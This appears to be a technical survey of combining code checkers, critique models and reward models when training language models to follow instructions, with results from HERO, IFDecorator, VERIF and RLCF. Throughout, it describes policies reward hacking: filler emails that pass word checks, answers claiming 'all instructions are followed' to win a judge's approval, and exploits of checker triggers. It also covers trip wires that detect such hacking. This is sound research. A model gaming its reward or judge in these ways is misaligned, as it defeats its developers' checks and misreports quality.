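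Normalising each score separately can magnify noise. If a reward model gives four equally good emails 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, the normalised scores are 0, +1.41, 0 and −1.41. These differences are about as large as the ones a checker produces when it finds a real failure. In a plain sum of scores between 0 and 1, a real difference on the checkers would far outweigh them. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving conversations, counts the same effect as an advantage when a score has little variation but a consistent signal, such as one for safety violations, because the score still has a strong effect on the policy.

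### When a strict rule gives every answer zero

All-or-nothing credit wastes some groups even with checkers alone, and it wastes more when an email must pass all three sources. Suppose 40% of the policy's emails pass the checkers, 50% satisfy the critique model and 50% exceed the reward-model threshold, all independently. Then about 19% of groups of sixteen contain no email that earns a reward, compared with fewer than one in a thousand with checkers alone.

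The mean and the product avoid this problem, but they can reinforce bad answers. Without email A, the conjunction gives B, C and D zero, so the group has no effect on training. Both the mean and the product give B an advantage of −1.41, C +0.84 and D +0.56, so the policy becomes more likely to write emails that are too long, like C, or blame the customer, like D. Reinforcing C may be useful, since it needs only a little trimming. It's less clear that first writing more fluent emails like D helps a policy learn to avoid blame.

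A conjunction also stops providing a useful training signal when the policy does well. Once all sixteen emails pass, they all earn 1, so training can't favor an excellent email over an adequate one. Pyatkin and colleagues' gate has the same limit, because all emails that meet every constraint and score above the threshold earn the same reward.

### Ranking within the checker's groups

Tao and colleagues developed HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) to keep the checker's decision while using the reward model to rank answers with the same result. The method first divides the answers to a prompt into those that pass the checker and those that fail. Within each set, it rescales the reward-model scores to a narrow range:

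$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,u & \text{if the answer fails,} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,u & \text{if it passes,} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{S - \min S}{\max S - \min S + \epsilon}.$$

The minimum and maximum cover only the answers in the same set, ε is again a tiny constant, and α and β set the width of the two ranges. When both are 0.1, failed answers score between −0.1 and 0.1 and passing answers score between 0.9 and 1.1, so a failed answer always scores lower than a passing one. Tao and colleagues used 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for harder or mixed problem sets.

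HERO also gives the policy a training signal when every answer has the same checker result. If all the answers fail, for example, the reward model alone determines their ranking. Their rewards differ by at most 0.2, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which produces advantages of normal size. The narrow ranges therefore limit the reward model's influence only in groups with both passes and failures.

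Ranking failed answers is useful in maths because a checker can reject correct answers, which a reward model may recognise. On 750 answers to problems that are difficult to check, the best checker Tao and colleagues tested accepted no wrong answers but only 68.4% of the correct ones. In an ablation, ranking the failed answers with the reward model helped more than ranking the passing ones. A word counter doesn't have this problem, since an email of 131 words does break the limit.

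Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 maths problems whose answers a program could check. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with easy-to-check answers and two with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded.

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Checker only | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

They also tried plain weighted sums, giving the checker 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. The best of these scored 58.7 on the easy-to-check benchmarks, almost the same as the checker alone. On HardVerify-Math, one of the two harder benchmarks, it scored 61.4, compared with 61.0 for the checker alone and 73.2 for HERO. That benchmark has only 250 problems, but a gap of about 12 points is too large to be noise alone. So in this experiment, adding the reward model helped only when the rule limited where its scores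 could count. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made little difference.

HERO also multiplies the rewards for a prompt by a larger factor when the reward-model scores vary more. This raised the HardVerify-Math score from 69.4 to 73.2. But as the formula is written, the factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so standard GRPO would cancel it when dividing by the standard deviation. The factor can affect training only if the developer applies it to the advantages or leaves out that division.

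HERO's results may not carry over to instruction following, because passing the checks is weaker evidence of a good email than a correct result is of a good solution. On the refund prompt, with α and β at 0.1 and both hard constraints required for a pass, the rewards are 1.1 for A, 0.9 for B, −0.1 for C and 1.1 for D. B, the filler email, still gets an advantage of +0.30, while C gets −1.71. If α and β are equal, they would have to exceed 0.25 for training to make B less likely, and A and D would still tie because HERO has no critique model.

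## When the sources disagree, which one should be believed?

A combination rule applies the same formula to the scores whichever source is right. The 131-word refund email got 0.5 from the checkers and 0.9 from the reward model, and both scores were fair, because the email broke the word limit but read well. If the email had been only 118 words long and the word counter faulty, the scores would have been the same, and training would have discouraged a good email. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

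Two sources contradict each other only when they judge the same property. A word counter and a reward model seldom do, so when their scores differ, the answer is often better in one respect than in another. If code and a critique model give different word counts for the same text, at least one of them is wrong.

### The checkers pass an answer that the reward model scores low

When a response passes the checkers but the reward model scores it low, the most likely cause after some training on checker rewards is an empty answer, such as a hundred words of filler with "invoice" in it twice. The reward model is right to score that email low, even though the checkers' counts are correct. The other possible cause is that the reward model favors long answers. It may score an 82-word email that explains the delay, apologises and gives a new date below a padded email of 118 words, even though the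 shorter email does everything the prompt asks.

A critique model can help separate the two cases if the developer asks it only whether the email tells the customer that a refund is delayed, as requested. The answer should be no for filler. If the answer is yes, the developer can compare the email's score with those of other emails of about the same length. If the email ranks well among them, its length probably explains the low score.

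Critique models accept some empty answers too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, mostly for maths and code. In one study, judges often approved answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. The average false-pass rate was 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. In another, training against a pass-or-fail judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty outputs. A few lines of code that reject blank and one-phrase answers before they reach the judge would stop the crudest cases.

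### The checkers fail an answer that the reward model scores high

This can mean a near miss, like the 131-word email, or a faulty checker. In maths, checkers often reject correct answers. *Cooper* (2025), a paper on training a policy and a reward model together, compared a rule-based checker called Math-Verify with a language model, Qwen3-4B, on the same labelled answers. Math-Verify accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, but it rejected another 204 correct ones, many of them in formats it couldn't parse. Qwen3-4B accepted 99% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. These figures imply that at least three-quarters of the answers Math-Verify rejected and Qwen3-4B accepted were correct.

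That result doesn't justify overruling checkers in general. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which most of the answers that verifiers disagreed about were wrong. They conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who built it.

A high reward-model score is also not evidence that an answer met its constraints. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to test their verifier on a benchmark that pairs a preferred answer with a less preferred one. Some preferred answers broke constraints and some less preferred ones met them all, so they had to build a new benchmark.

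Developers may be too quick to blame the policy, though. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests coding agents on reviving old software, reports 28 defects in its own verifiers. Of these, 24 caused false fails and 2 caused false passes. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. Software tests are more complicated than a word count, but the IFEval checks described earlier also went into use before anyone noticed their bugs.

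A simple precaution is to have the checker record what it measured as well as the verdict. A developer can then confirm a result such as "131 words, limit 120" by hand in a minute. If the count is wrong, the developer can fix the code and rescore the answers. Otherwise the checker should stay as it is, though the developer can give near misses partial credit.

Leaving a false fail in place can change how the policy writes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies this with a checker that rejects correct maths answers whenever they contain a common formatting marker. A policy can regain its reward by dropping the marker, which is harmless in maths. But if a faulty word counter counted the order details at the foot of the refund email, the policy could learn to leave out information the customer needs.

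### Code and a critique model give different counts

On word counts, the code deserves more trust, provided it counts what the user meant. For example, a user might ask for "an email of 80 to 120 words" and get one with a 116-word body and a six-word subject line. The code counts 122 words and fails it, while the critique model accepts it. The critique model may have miscounted, or it may have left out the subject line, which is a reasonable reading of the request. The developer can find out which by asking it to copy out the text it counted, then choose one reading for all emails and leave the counting to the code.

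*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instruction following for AI agents, has a category for such cases. Under its guidelines, code checks a constraint if simple logic can verify it on the whole response, and a language model checks it if it takes open-ended judgement. When the constraint applies to only one part of the response, such as the introduction, a language model extracts that part and code then does the counting. For the refund email, the model would find the body and code would count its words.

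Su and colleagues' system, NSVIF, has a language model write a checker for each constraint that code can test. If the code crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If those fail, a language model judges the constraint directly. This keeps an evaluation running, but it can mean that a word limit is checked by a language model, the source that is worst at counting. In training, it is probably safer to drop the prompt.

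Code that runs can still be wrong, and the more a check has to do, the more testing it needs. Peng and colleagues found that language models write simple checks reliably. But in one of the software studies that Gupta and Joshi cover, tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution.

### The critique model and the reward model differ on tone

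Suppose the critique model accepts an email as warm and the reward model gives it a low score. The low score may be due to clumsy sentences or a missing date rather than the tone, since the reward model gives a single score for the whole email. A developer can test this by rewriting the email so that only the tone changes and scoring both versions. If the score barely changes, the two models don't disagree about tone.

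If it does move, neither source can settle the disagreement. Su and colleagues point out that different people, and different models, can perceive the same text differently, so a verdict on tone holds only for the model and prompt that produced it. The best available reference is a set of emails that several people have labelled only for warmth. If people mostly agree, the developer can use the source that matches them more often. If they split, "warm" is too vague to reward reliably. A narrower question, such as whether the email acknowledges the inconvenience, will get more consistent verdicts, but it adds a requirement that the user never stated.

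Asking a judge about one constraint per call also reduces errors, as the earlier comparisons with human experts showed. Judges tend to make the same errors, so a second judge is more useful for finding emails that people should label than for outvoting the first.

Sometimes a critique model approves a response because it contains a claim that the instructions were followed. In early training runs for *AdvancedIF* (2025), the policy added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the critique model rewarded them. A sentence such as "We write this warmly and without blaming you" could have the same effect in a refund email. The researchers added two criteria to every prompt, one of them requiring the response to be free of artefacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments. They also trained the critique model. Its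 agreement with human labels, measured by the F1 score (1 is perfect), was 0.656 after supervised training and 0.728 after reinforcement learning, so it still made many mistakes.

### When the request and the constraint really conflict

Sources can disagree even when all of them are right. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for a one-sentence summary of a text, with each word of the summary starting with the next letter of the alphabet. "Analysts believe costs doubled" follows the rule, but it may omit whose costs they were and why they rose. The best ordinary summary would break the rule almost at once. A checker should pass the alphabetical summary and fail the ordinary one, and a good reward model should prefer the ordinary one, so more accurate sources wouldn't remove the disagreement.

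The designer has to choose whether the constraint or the request takes priority. If the constraint comes first, the reward should rank summaries by quality only among those that obey the alphabet rule. If the request comes first, a summary should earn credit for obeying the rule only once it is good enough to use. Pyatkin and colleagues mention another option, an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by where they come from or by their role in the prompt. Under this ranking, a company's standing limit of 120 words per email could override a customer-service agent's request to include a full account history.

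If no one deliberately chooses which source takes priority, the priority depends on how the model was trained. Pyatkin and colleagues compared constraint scores with quality ratings for answers from four released models. The two measures agreed most for Tülu 3 70B. Their correlation was most negative for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which suggests that this model tends to favor the constraint over the request.

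A conflict can also be used to excuse reward hacking. An answer that passes the checks but is poor should be compared with the best answer that also passes, and for the refund prompt, a good 100-word email is easy to write. Yoon and colleagues roughly estimate how much the constraints themselves reduce quality. Among answers that failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by only 0.28 points with CALIF, their likelihood bonus, compared with 2.05 points with checkers alone. Much of the larger loss was therefore probably avoidable. The comparison somewhat favors CALIF, because it raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points and checkers alone raised it by 18.0, so the prompts on which CALIF newly succeeded may have been easier.

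The type of constraint also matters. With checkers alone, word-level constraints brought the largest gain in constraint satisfaction and the largest loss of quality, and answers became much shorter. These constraints are the most likely to conflict with a request because they restrict every word of the answer. Pyatkin's team checked its benchmark prompts by hand and excluded those where a model could fulfil only the request or only the constraint. A developer can do the same with training prompts, at least for the constraint types that cause most of the problems.

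### Repairing the sources before training

A developer can do much of this work before training the policy. They can score a few thousand of the policy's answers with every source and draw a sample from each kind of disagreement. People then label each property separately, so that a verdict on warmth doesn't depend on the word count. The sample should also include answers that all the sources accept because, as Afrin and Shihab's calculation showed, an error that the sources share never appears as a disagreement.

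Checkers need tests of their own. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a paper on judging code, tested its checks with sixteen deliberately broken programs. The checks caught fifteen. They missed one that reordered the user's list, because the sample list in the test was already in order. The researchers also traced each check to a sentence in the task description, to catch checks that added requirements. For the refund prompt, suitable test cases would be emails of 79, 80, 120 and 121 words, and emails that use "invoice" one, two and three times, with some of those uses in capitals or at the end of a sentence.

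Contradictory prompts must be removed because no answer can earn the full reward. Two reasonable constraints can be impossible to satisfy together, such as "at most 50 words" and "three paragraphs of at least 30 words each". The strongest evidence that a prompt can be satisfied is an answer that passes every check. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* warns that in software, a reference solution may pass only because it shares assumptions with the grading code, so its success doesn't prove that someone following the written instructions could pass.

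The labels also show which source to use for each property. Let ρ⁺ be the share of bad answers that a source accepts and ρ⁻ the share of good answers that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi use

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

which is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between good and bad answers shrinks in proportion to J. In one maths study, a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, which gives 0.50. The same calculation for "warm" might favor the critique model, and for "80 to 120 words" it will almost certainly favor code.

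When two sources have similar values of J, the one with fewer false passes is the better choice. In a coding experiment with J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

J doesn't measure whether the policy can learn to cause the errors, which according to Gupta and Joshi matters more than how often they occur. In an arithmetic experiment they describe, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger for a false pass was instead an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy used it at the start. So when people label a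 sample of false passes, they should look for a phrase or format that the answers share, even if such answers are still rare.

The labelling needs repeating during the run, because error rates change as the answers change. In one study, the share of wrong answers a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

### IFDecorator's filter for training prompts

IFDecorator (Guo et al., August 2025) combines several of these precautions in one training system. It filters prompts by difficulty, lets a critique model veto answers that the other checks accept, and measures hacking with traps that don't affect the reward.

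The training data began as 341,000 instructions from public datasets. Near-duplicates and unclear or contradictory instructions were removed, and 21,000 were drawn from the rest. A language model then made these harder over five rounds. In round n, it rewrote each instruction n times, and a program added as many as 3n checkable constraints of the IFEval type. Language models, given separate prompts, also checked whether the new version made sense and kept every essential part of the original.

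After each round, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each instruction. An instruction stayed in the dataset if one to four of the answers passed all its checks. Otherwise, it went back for another round. At the end, 7,324 instructions met this standard, and Guo's team discarded 10,772 for which no answer had passed. They also removed maths, code and reasoning tasks, which the system can't score properly without a reference answer. That left 3,625 prompts for training and 200 for validation.

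Zero passes out of eight doesn't prove that a prompt is contradictory. If a model passes 10% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts in about 43% of cases, so the discarded set must include some prompts that were merely hard. That may be an acceptable loss, because such prompts teach little. During training the policy wrote five answers per prompt, and at a pass rate of one in eight about half of such groups contain no success at all. At a pass rate of one half, only about 6% of groups give identical rewards. (The 7-billion-parameter policy was weaker than the model that set the difficulty, so its own pass rates were probably lower.)

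### A critique model with a veto

The filter can't stop a policy from passing the checks with an empty answer. To catch such answers, Guo's team added *IntentCheck*, a call to a language model that judges whether the answer does what the user wanted. Its template appears to use a version of the instruction without the strict constraints, so that an answer can't pass just by meeting a word count. For the refund prompt, the judge would be given roughly "Write an email telling a customer that a refund is delayed".

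Under the IntentCheck prompt, the judge checks whether the answer meets the core objective, whether its reasoning is coherent, whether it suits the kind of instruction (a question, a task or a piece of creative writing), and whether it is safe. If the answer fails any of these checks, the judge returns "no". Scripts for the hard constraints and separate model calls for the soft ones also return verdicts. The answer gets a reward of 1 only if every verdict is positive, so a page of filler that passes the scripts still gets 0.

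Guo and colleagues report that IntentCheck reduced the hack rate on their trap prompts from 14.53% to 7.60%. They don't specify which training run or step the 14.53% comes from. It is far below the 65.7% peak they measured with scripts alone, so these results don't establish that IntentCheck reduced the rate from 65.7% to 7.60%.

IntentCheck still reduced hacking substantially when a 7-billion-parameter judge replaced the 32-billion-parameter one, which was only slightly better. Removing the model-judged soft constraints raised the hack rate slightly, which suggests that scripts are easier to exploit than model judgements.

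With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.7% on IFEval by the strict measure, while a run without IntentCheck reached 90.0%. If both figures use the same measure, IntentCheck's veto lowered the score by about six points. Some of that loss was probably worth accepting, because IFEval gives full credit to answers that ignore the request.

The other ablations changed one part of the system at a time. All the runs in the table started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the last column is the average score on twelve benchmarks of general ability.

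| Version | IFEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6 | 67.0 |
| Full IFDecorator | 83.7 | 67.2 |
| Maths, code and reasoning prompts kept | 79.3 | 62.4 |
| Prompts that no answer passed kept | 79.1 | 66.5 |
| One question per soft constraint instead of a checklist | 79.5 | 64.0 |
| Penalty for drift added | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| 7B judge instead of 32B | 81.9 | 64.7 |

Maths and code prompts harmed general ability the most. The judge had no reference answers for them, so it presumably rewarded wrong solutions, and no combination rule could have corrected that.

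Telling the judge to fail an answer for any single flaw also makes it more likely to veto good emails, but Guo's team didn't report how often IntentCheck rejected answers that people would accept. The veto also takes a lot of compute. A run with a 7-billion-parameter policy took about 35 hours on eight GPUs, with eight more for the judge.

### Trip wires and what they miss

The 14.53% and 7.60% come from *trip wires*, the trap prompts and pattern detectors described earlier. Keeping them out of the reward protects the measurement only from direct optimisation. The one-word answer "config", which Yoon's team found after training on checkers, matches none of the four listed patterns. One hacked answer that Guo and colleagues print is also hard to describe as a pattern. The task was to write a dialogue about technology in three bullet points, but the model's bullets described the task, including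 "a concise question", and contained no dialogue. A detector for dummy list entries might catch that wording but miss a smoother version.

Patterns can also raise false alarms. A refund email that begins "Dear [name]" contains a placeholder, but that greeting is sensible when the prompt doesn't give the customer's name. Whether a detector flags it depends on which patterns its author listed for that prompt.

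Guo's team doesn't state how many trap prompts there were, which makes the main result hard to judge. With 100 prompts, the two rates would mean about 15 hacked answers against 8, which could be chance, but with 1,000 prompts chance would be very unlikely. The rate could also fall because the policy had moved to exploits that nobody had listed. To find those, people have to read some of the answers that pass every check, and they can then write new traps for them.

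## Does training on combined sources beat training on one?

Because each source misses different failures, a reward that combines them should be harder to exploit than any one alone. Several groups have tested parts of this argument by training the same policy with and without one of the sources. Most found that the combination did better, but the benefit varied with the starting model, the critique model and the prompts. One group found almost no benefit.

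### Coverage and redundancy

Combining sources can add *coverage*, meaning that the reward depends on more of what the user asked for. If code counts the words in the refund email and a critique model judges its warmth, the reward covers both properties. But only one source checks each property, so a critique model that accepts 45% of cold emails will still accept 45% of them when code counts the words.

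*Redundancy* requires two sources that judge the same property. Suppose a critique model accepts 20% of the bad emails, a reward model accepts 45%, and an email must pass both. If their errors are independent, 9% of the bad emails get through. If the reward model accepts every bad email that the critique model accepts, 20% get through and the reward model adds no protection.

Even if the figure starts at 9%, training tends to raise it. Both models might rate an email highly because it promises a refund by Friday, which sounds helpful, even though the company never gave a date. Such emails earn the full reward, so the policy learns to write more of them.

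Each additional source with a veto also rejects some good emails. If three sources each wrongly reject 5% of good emails and their errors are independent, together they reject about 14.3% of them, since 0.95³ is about 0.857.

Researchers can test coverage by removing the only source that judges some constraints. To test redundancy, they have to add a second source for constraints that already have one. Most of the training experiments test coverage.

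### What code and a critique model each add

Peng and colleagues used VERIF's reward, the average of a code verdict and a verdict from QwQ-32B, to train a version of Tülu 3 that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. The model's IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5. The training prompts were all single-turn and in English, but the model also improved on conversations in other languages and on instructions in system prompts.

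The finished Tülu 3 model scores 79.7 on IFEval. Its developers trained it from the same starting point as the VERIF model, first with about 271,000 preference pairs and then with checkers. It remains slightly ahead of the VERIF model on FollowBench, which has both hard and soft constraints, and far ahead on AlpacaEval 2, at 39.9 against 22.0.

Peng and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed or replaced. IFEval contains only hard constraints, Multi-IF extends the same kinds of constraint to three-turn conversations in several languages, and CFBench includes soft constraints.

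| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones (VERIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, none for hard ones | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, none for soft ones | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| VERIF with Qwen2.5-72B instead of QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

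The full combination leads on IFEval and Multi-IF and is one point behind on CFBench. Most of its advantage on IFEval comes from rewarding the hard constraints at all, whether a model or code checks them. The policy scored 76.2 when QwQ-32B judged only the soft constraints. Having QwQ-32B judge the hard constraints too added 5.5 points, and checking them with code instead added another 2.8. With 541 prompts and one training run per reward, a difference of 2.8 points could be due to chance. Peng and colleagues also used IFEval to choose which checkpoint to keep from each run, so all the IFEval scores are probably a little too high.

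Using a better critique model made more difference than adding code. When Qwen2.5-72B judged the soft constraints and code checked the hard ones, the policy scored 76.9 on IFEval, almost five points less than when QwQ-32B judged both kinds. Adding code checkers to a weak critique model may therefore produce a worse reward than using a strong critique model alone.

The policy rewarded only by code verifiers did worst on all three benchmarks, and its CFBench result fell below its starting score. Most of the constraints in its training prompts were soft, so it could violate them without losing reward.

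These results don't establish that the critique model protects the quality of ordinary answers. Training with VERIF raised one model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' model scored lower after training on checkers alone. But their model had already been trained on preferences, and the two models finished with about the same score. Peng and colleagues also trained a reasoning model with VERIF, and its score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. They didn't report AlpacaEval 2 scores for the runs with parts of the reward removed, which would have been the fairer comparison.

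### Training on hard constraints alone

Zeng and colleagues, who had compared critique models with human experts, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dataset. They trained four models on hard constraints only, soft constraints only, and a mixture. Code checked the hard constraints and Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones. An answer earned 1 if it met every constraint and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average score over five benchmarks.

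| Model | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.56 | 57.85 | 55.18 | 57.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.98 | 64.70 | 62.43 | 65.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.58 | 62.37 | 61.54 | 61.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.65 | 46.50 | 44.11 | 46.74 |

In Zeng and colleagues' results, training on hard constraints alone and training on mixed data are roughly tied on average. Mixed training is slightly ahead for two of the four models, and the averages never differ by more than 0.6 points. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that models trained on hard constraints consistently outperform those trained on mixed data. Three of the five benchmarks also contain only hard constraints, which favors hard-only training. On CFBench, mixed training matched hard-only training for two models and beat it by two or three points for the other two.

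The tie is still surprising, because policies that had never been rewarded for meeting a soft constraint improved by two to five points on CFBench. They also beat the policies rewarded only for soft constraints on average for all four models. Training on word counts apparently made them better at following other instructions too.

Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the precision of the reward. When they replaced some hard-constraint rewards with 1 so that the three kinds of training had similar rates of false passes, the IFEval scores were nearly the same. They also found that performance improved as the number of constraints in each training prompt rose to about a quarter of the original number, then declined slightly.

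Zeng and colleagues' account of what the policy learns is more speculative. After hard-only training, the policy's attention weights shifted from the constraints towards the rest of the prompt, and after soft-only training they shifted the other way. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a general skill of following instructions, which no longer requires much attention to the constraint text, but they acknowledge that they have no quantitative test of this skill. A policy can also attend to the request and still answer it badly. The five benchmarks mostly score constraints, so they wouldn't reveal the loss of response quality that Yoon and colleagues found after training on checkers alone.

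### Why the two results differ

The scores aren't comparable between the two papers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 74 on CFBench according to Peng and colleagues and 44 according to Zeng and colleagues, so they must have scored the benchmark differently. The changes within each paper still conflict, since training on code alone lowered the score by four points in one and raised it in the other.

A difference in judges explains only part of this. When Zeng and colleagues tested both critique models, Qwen3-32B caught fewer bad answers than QwQ-32B, so their mixed runs had a noisier reward. When Peng and colleagues used a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-72B, the combination lost most of its lead over code alone on IFEval (76.9 against 74.7) but still led by 12 points on CFBench. A weak judge could explain the tie on hard constraints, but not why training only on hard constraints gave good results on soft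 ones.

The starting models differed too. Peng and colleagues' model had not yet been trained on preferences, while Zeng and colleagues used released chat models whose training was already complete. The chat models may have needed only to become more inclined to follow instructions in general, which training with checkers can achieve. Neither group ran the comparison on both kinds of model.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups removed the soft constraints differently. In Peng and colleagues' code-only run, the soft constraints apparently stayed in the prompts. A policy asked for a warm email of 80 to 120 words would earn the same reward for a cold one of that length, so it could learn to ignore instructions about tone. Zeng and colleagues describe a training set with only hard constraints. Their policy would be asked only for the word count, so training wouldn't teach it to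 ignore tone.

It is unclear how Zeng and colleagues built that training set. They state that 22.3% of the dataset's prompts have hard constraints, but Peng and colleagues report that 22.3% of the *constraints* are hard, with an average of 6.2 constraints per prompt. If hard and soft constraints occurred at random, only about one prompt in 10,000 would have no soft constraints. Zeng and colleagues probably deleted the soft constraints from the prompts, which would have made the prompts much shorter and easier.

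Under an all-or-nothing reward, prompts with fewer constraints are much more likely to produce a rewarded answer. Suppose the policy meets each constraint 70% of the time, independently, and writes eight answers per prompt, as in these runs. About 37% of these groups of eight would earn no reward with six constraints, compared with fewer than 1% with two. Mixed training may have done no better than hard-only training partly because so many of its prompts gave the policy nothing to learn from.

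The final recipe in *Precision over Diversity* supports this explanation. Zeng and colleagues first trained for a few epochs and discarded every prompt on which no answer had earned a reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, this filter raised the average from 57.26 with ordinary mixed data to 62.73, and limiting each prompt to at most one soft constraint raised it to 64.79. The filter produced nearly three-quarters of the total gain. A group of answers with no rewards has zero advantages, so the filter probably helped by using each training step on prompts that gave a learning signal. Zeng and colleagues instead describe the discarded prompts as noise.

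This recipe still uses a critique model for the remaining soft constraints. It scored higher than hard-only training on all five benchmarks, including 57 versus 49 on CFBench for the 7-billion-parameter model. But Zeng and colleagues didn't apply the filter to hard-only data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the soft constraints contributed.

### Two sources for the same checklist item

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides the clearest test of redundancy. Its method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), grades answers against a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B answers of varying quality, and it wrote the checklists and weighted each question by importance. The same model then graded each answer 25 times on every question, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged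 the grades to reduce noise.

If a program could check an item exactly, the model wrote one, and the program's score (0 or 100) was averaged with the critique model's grade. In one example, the user wanted a short greeting translated into Spanish. One answer was correct, and the other started in Spanish but broke down into fragments of several languages. The program gave both answers 100, while the critique model gave the correct answer 95.2 and the other 0. Averaging kept the bad answer from earning full credit despite the program's error.

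The researchers used the weighted scores to choose pairs of better and worse answers for DPO, so the experiment doesn't test a reward during online reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared RLCF with two reward models and with a critique model that gave one overall grade. FollowBench scores are the share of answers that met every constraint.

| How the pairs were chosen | IFEval, strict | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
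|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| One overall grade | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| RLCF | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

RLCF was the only method that didn't lower any of these scores, though it barely changed the strict IFEval score. But the paper's title is too broad, because the Skywork model did better than RLCF on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, both of which test answers to ordinary requests. Skywork did worse on IFEval and FollowBench, as one would expect of a model that scores overall quality.

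Training on both the programs and the critique model's grades worked a little better than training on either alone. The combination scored 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 73.8 without the programs and 73.6 without the critique model's grades. Both of the reduced versions were still better than no training. Removing the programs directly tests whether they are redundant, because the critique model still grades every item. Removing the critique model's grades probably reduced coverage too, since many items have no program.

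The results for particular kinds of constraint are harder to explain. Without the programs, the policy did better on format constraints (68.7 against 64.0), where one would expect programs to help most, and much worse on content constraints (55.2 against 66.4). All the content scores are multiples of 0.8, which suggests that the category has about 125 prompts, so chance may account for some of these differences.

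Adding programs as a second source of reward hurt the base model, which had no instruction training. RLCF scored 51.7 on FollowBench and 19.4 on Arena-Hard with programs, compared with 55.3 and 23.1 without them. The researchers didn't use the test cases and filters that earlier work had used to remove faulty programs, so bad programs may have added errors to items that the critique model had graded correctly. However, that doesn't explain why only the base model got worse.

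### Rubrics, an overall grade and code

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained with a reward closer to the full three-source design. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric (a weighted list of criteria) for each prompt, and another model writes checkers for the hard constraints. All answers to a prompt then face the same criteria. During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judges each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and separately grades the whole answer from 0 to 10. The reward is

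$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha},$$

where s<sub>r</sub> is the rubric score, s<sub>c</sub> the share of checks passed and s<sub>g</sub> the overall grade, all scaled from 0 to 1. A prompt without hard constraints has no code term, and the divisor is then 1 + α. The weight α falls steadily during training, on the theory that an overall grade is most useful while answers are still poor.

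The overall grade serves the same purpose as the reward model in the three-source design, but it comes from the same critique model that judges the rubric. Weng and colleagues used a trained reward model only as a baseline. To compare rewards, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with each one, using the same prompts and settings.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
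| Skywork reward model alone | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall grade alone | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric alone | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall grade | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall grade and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

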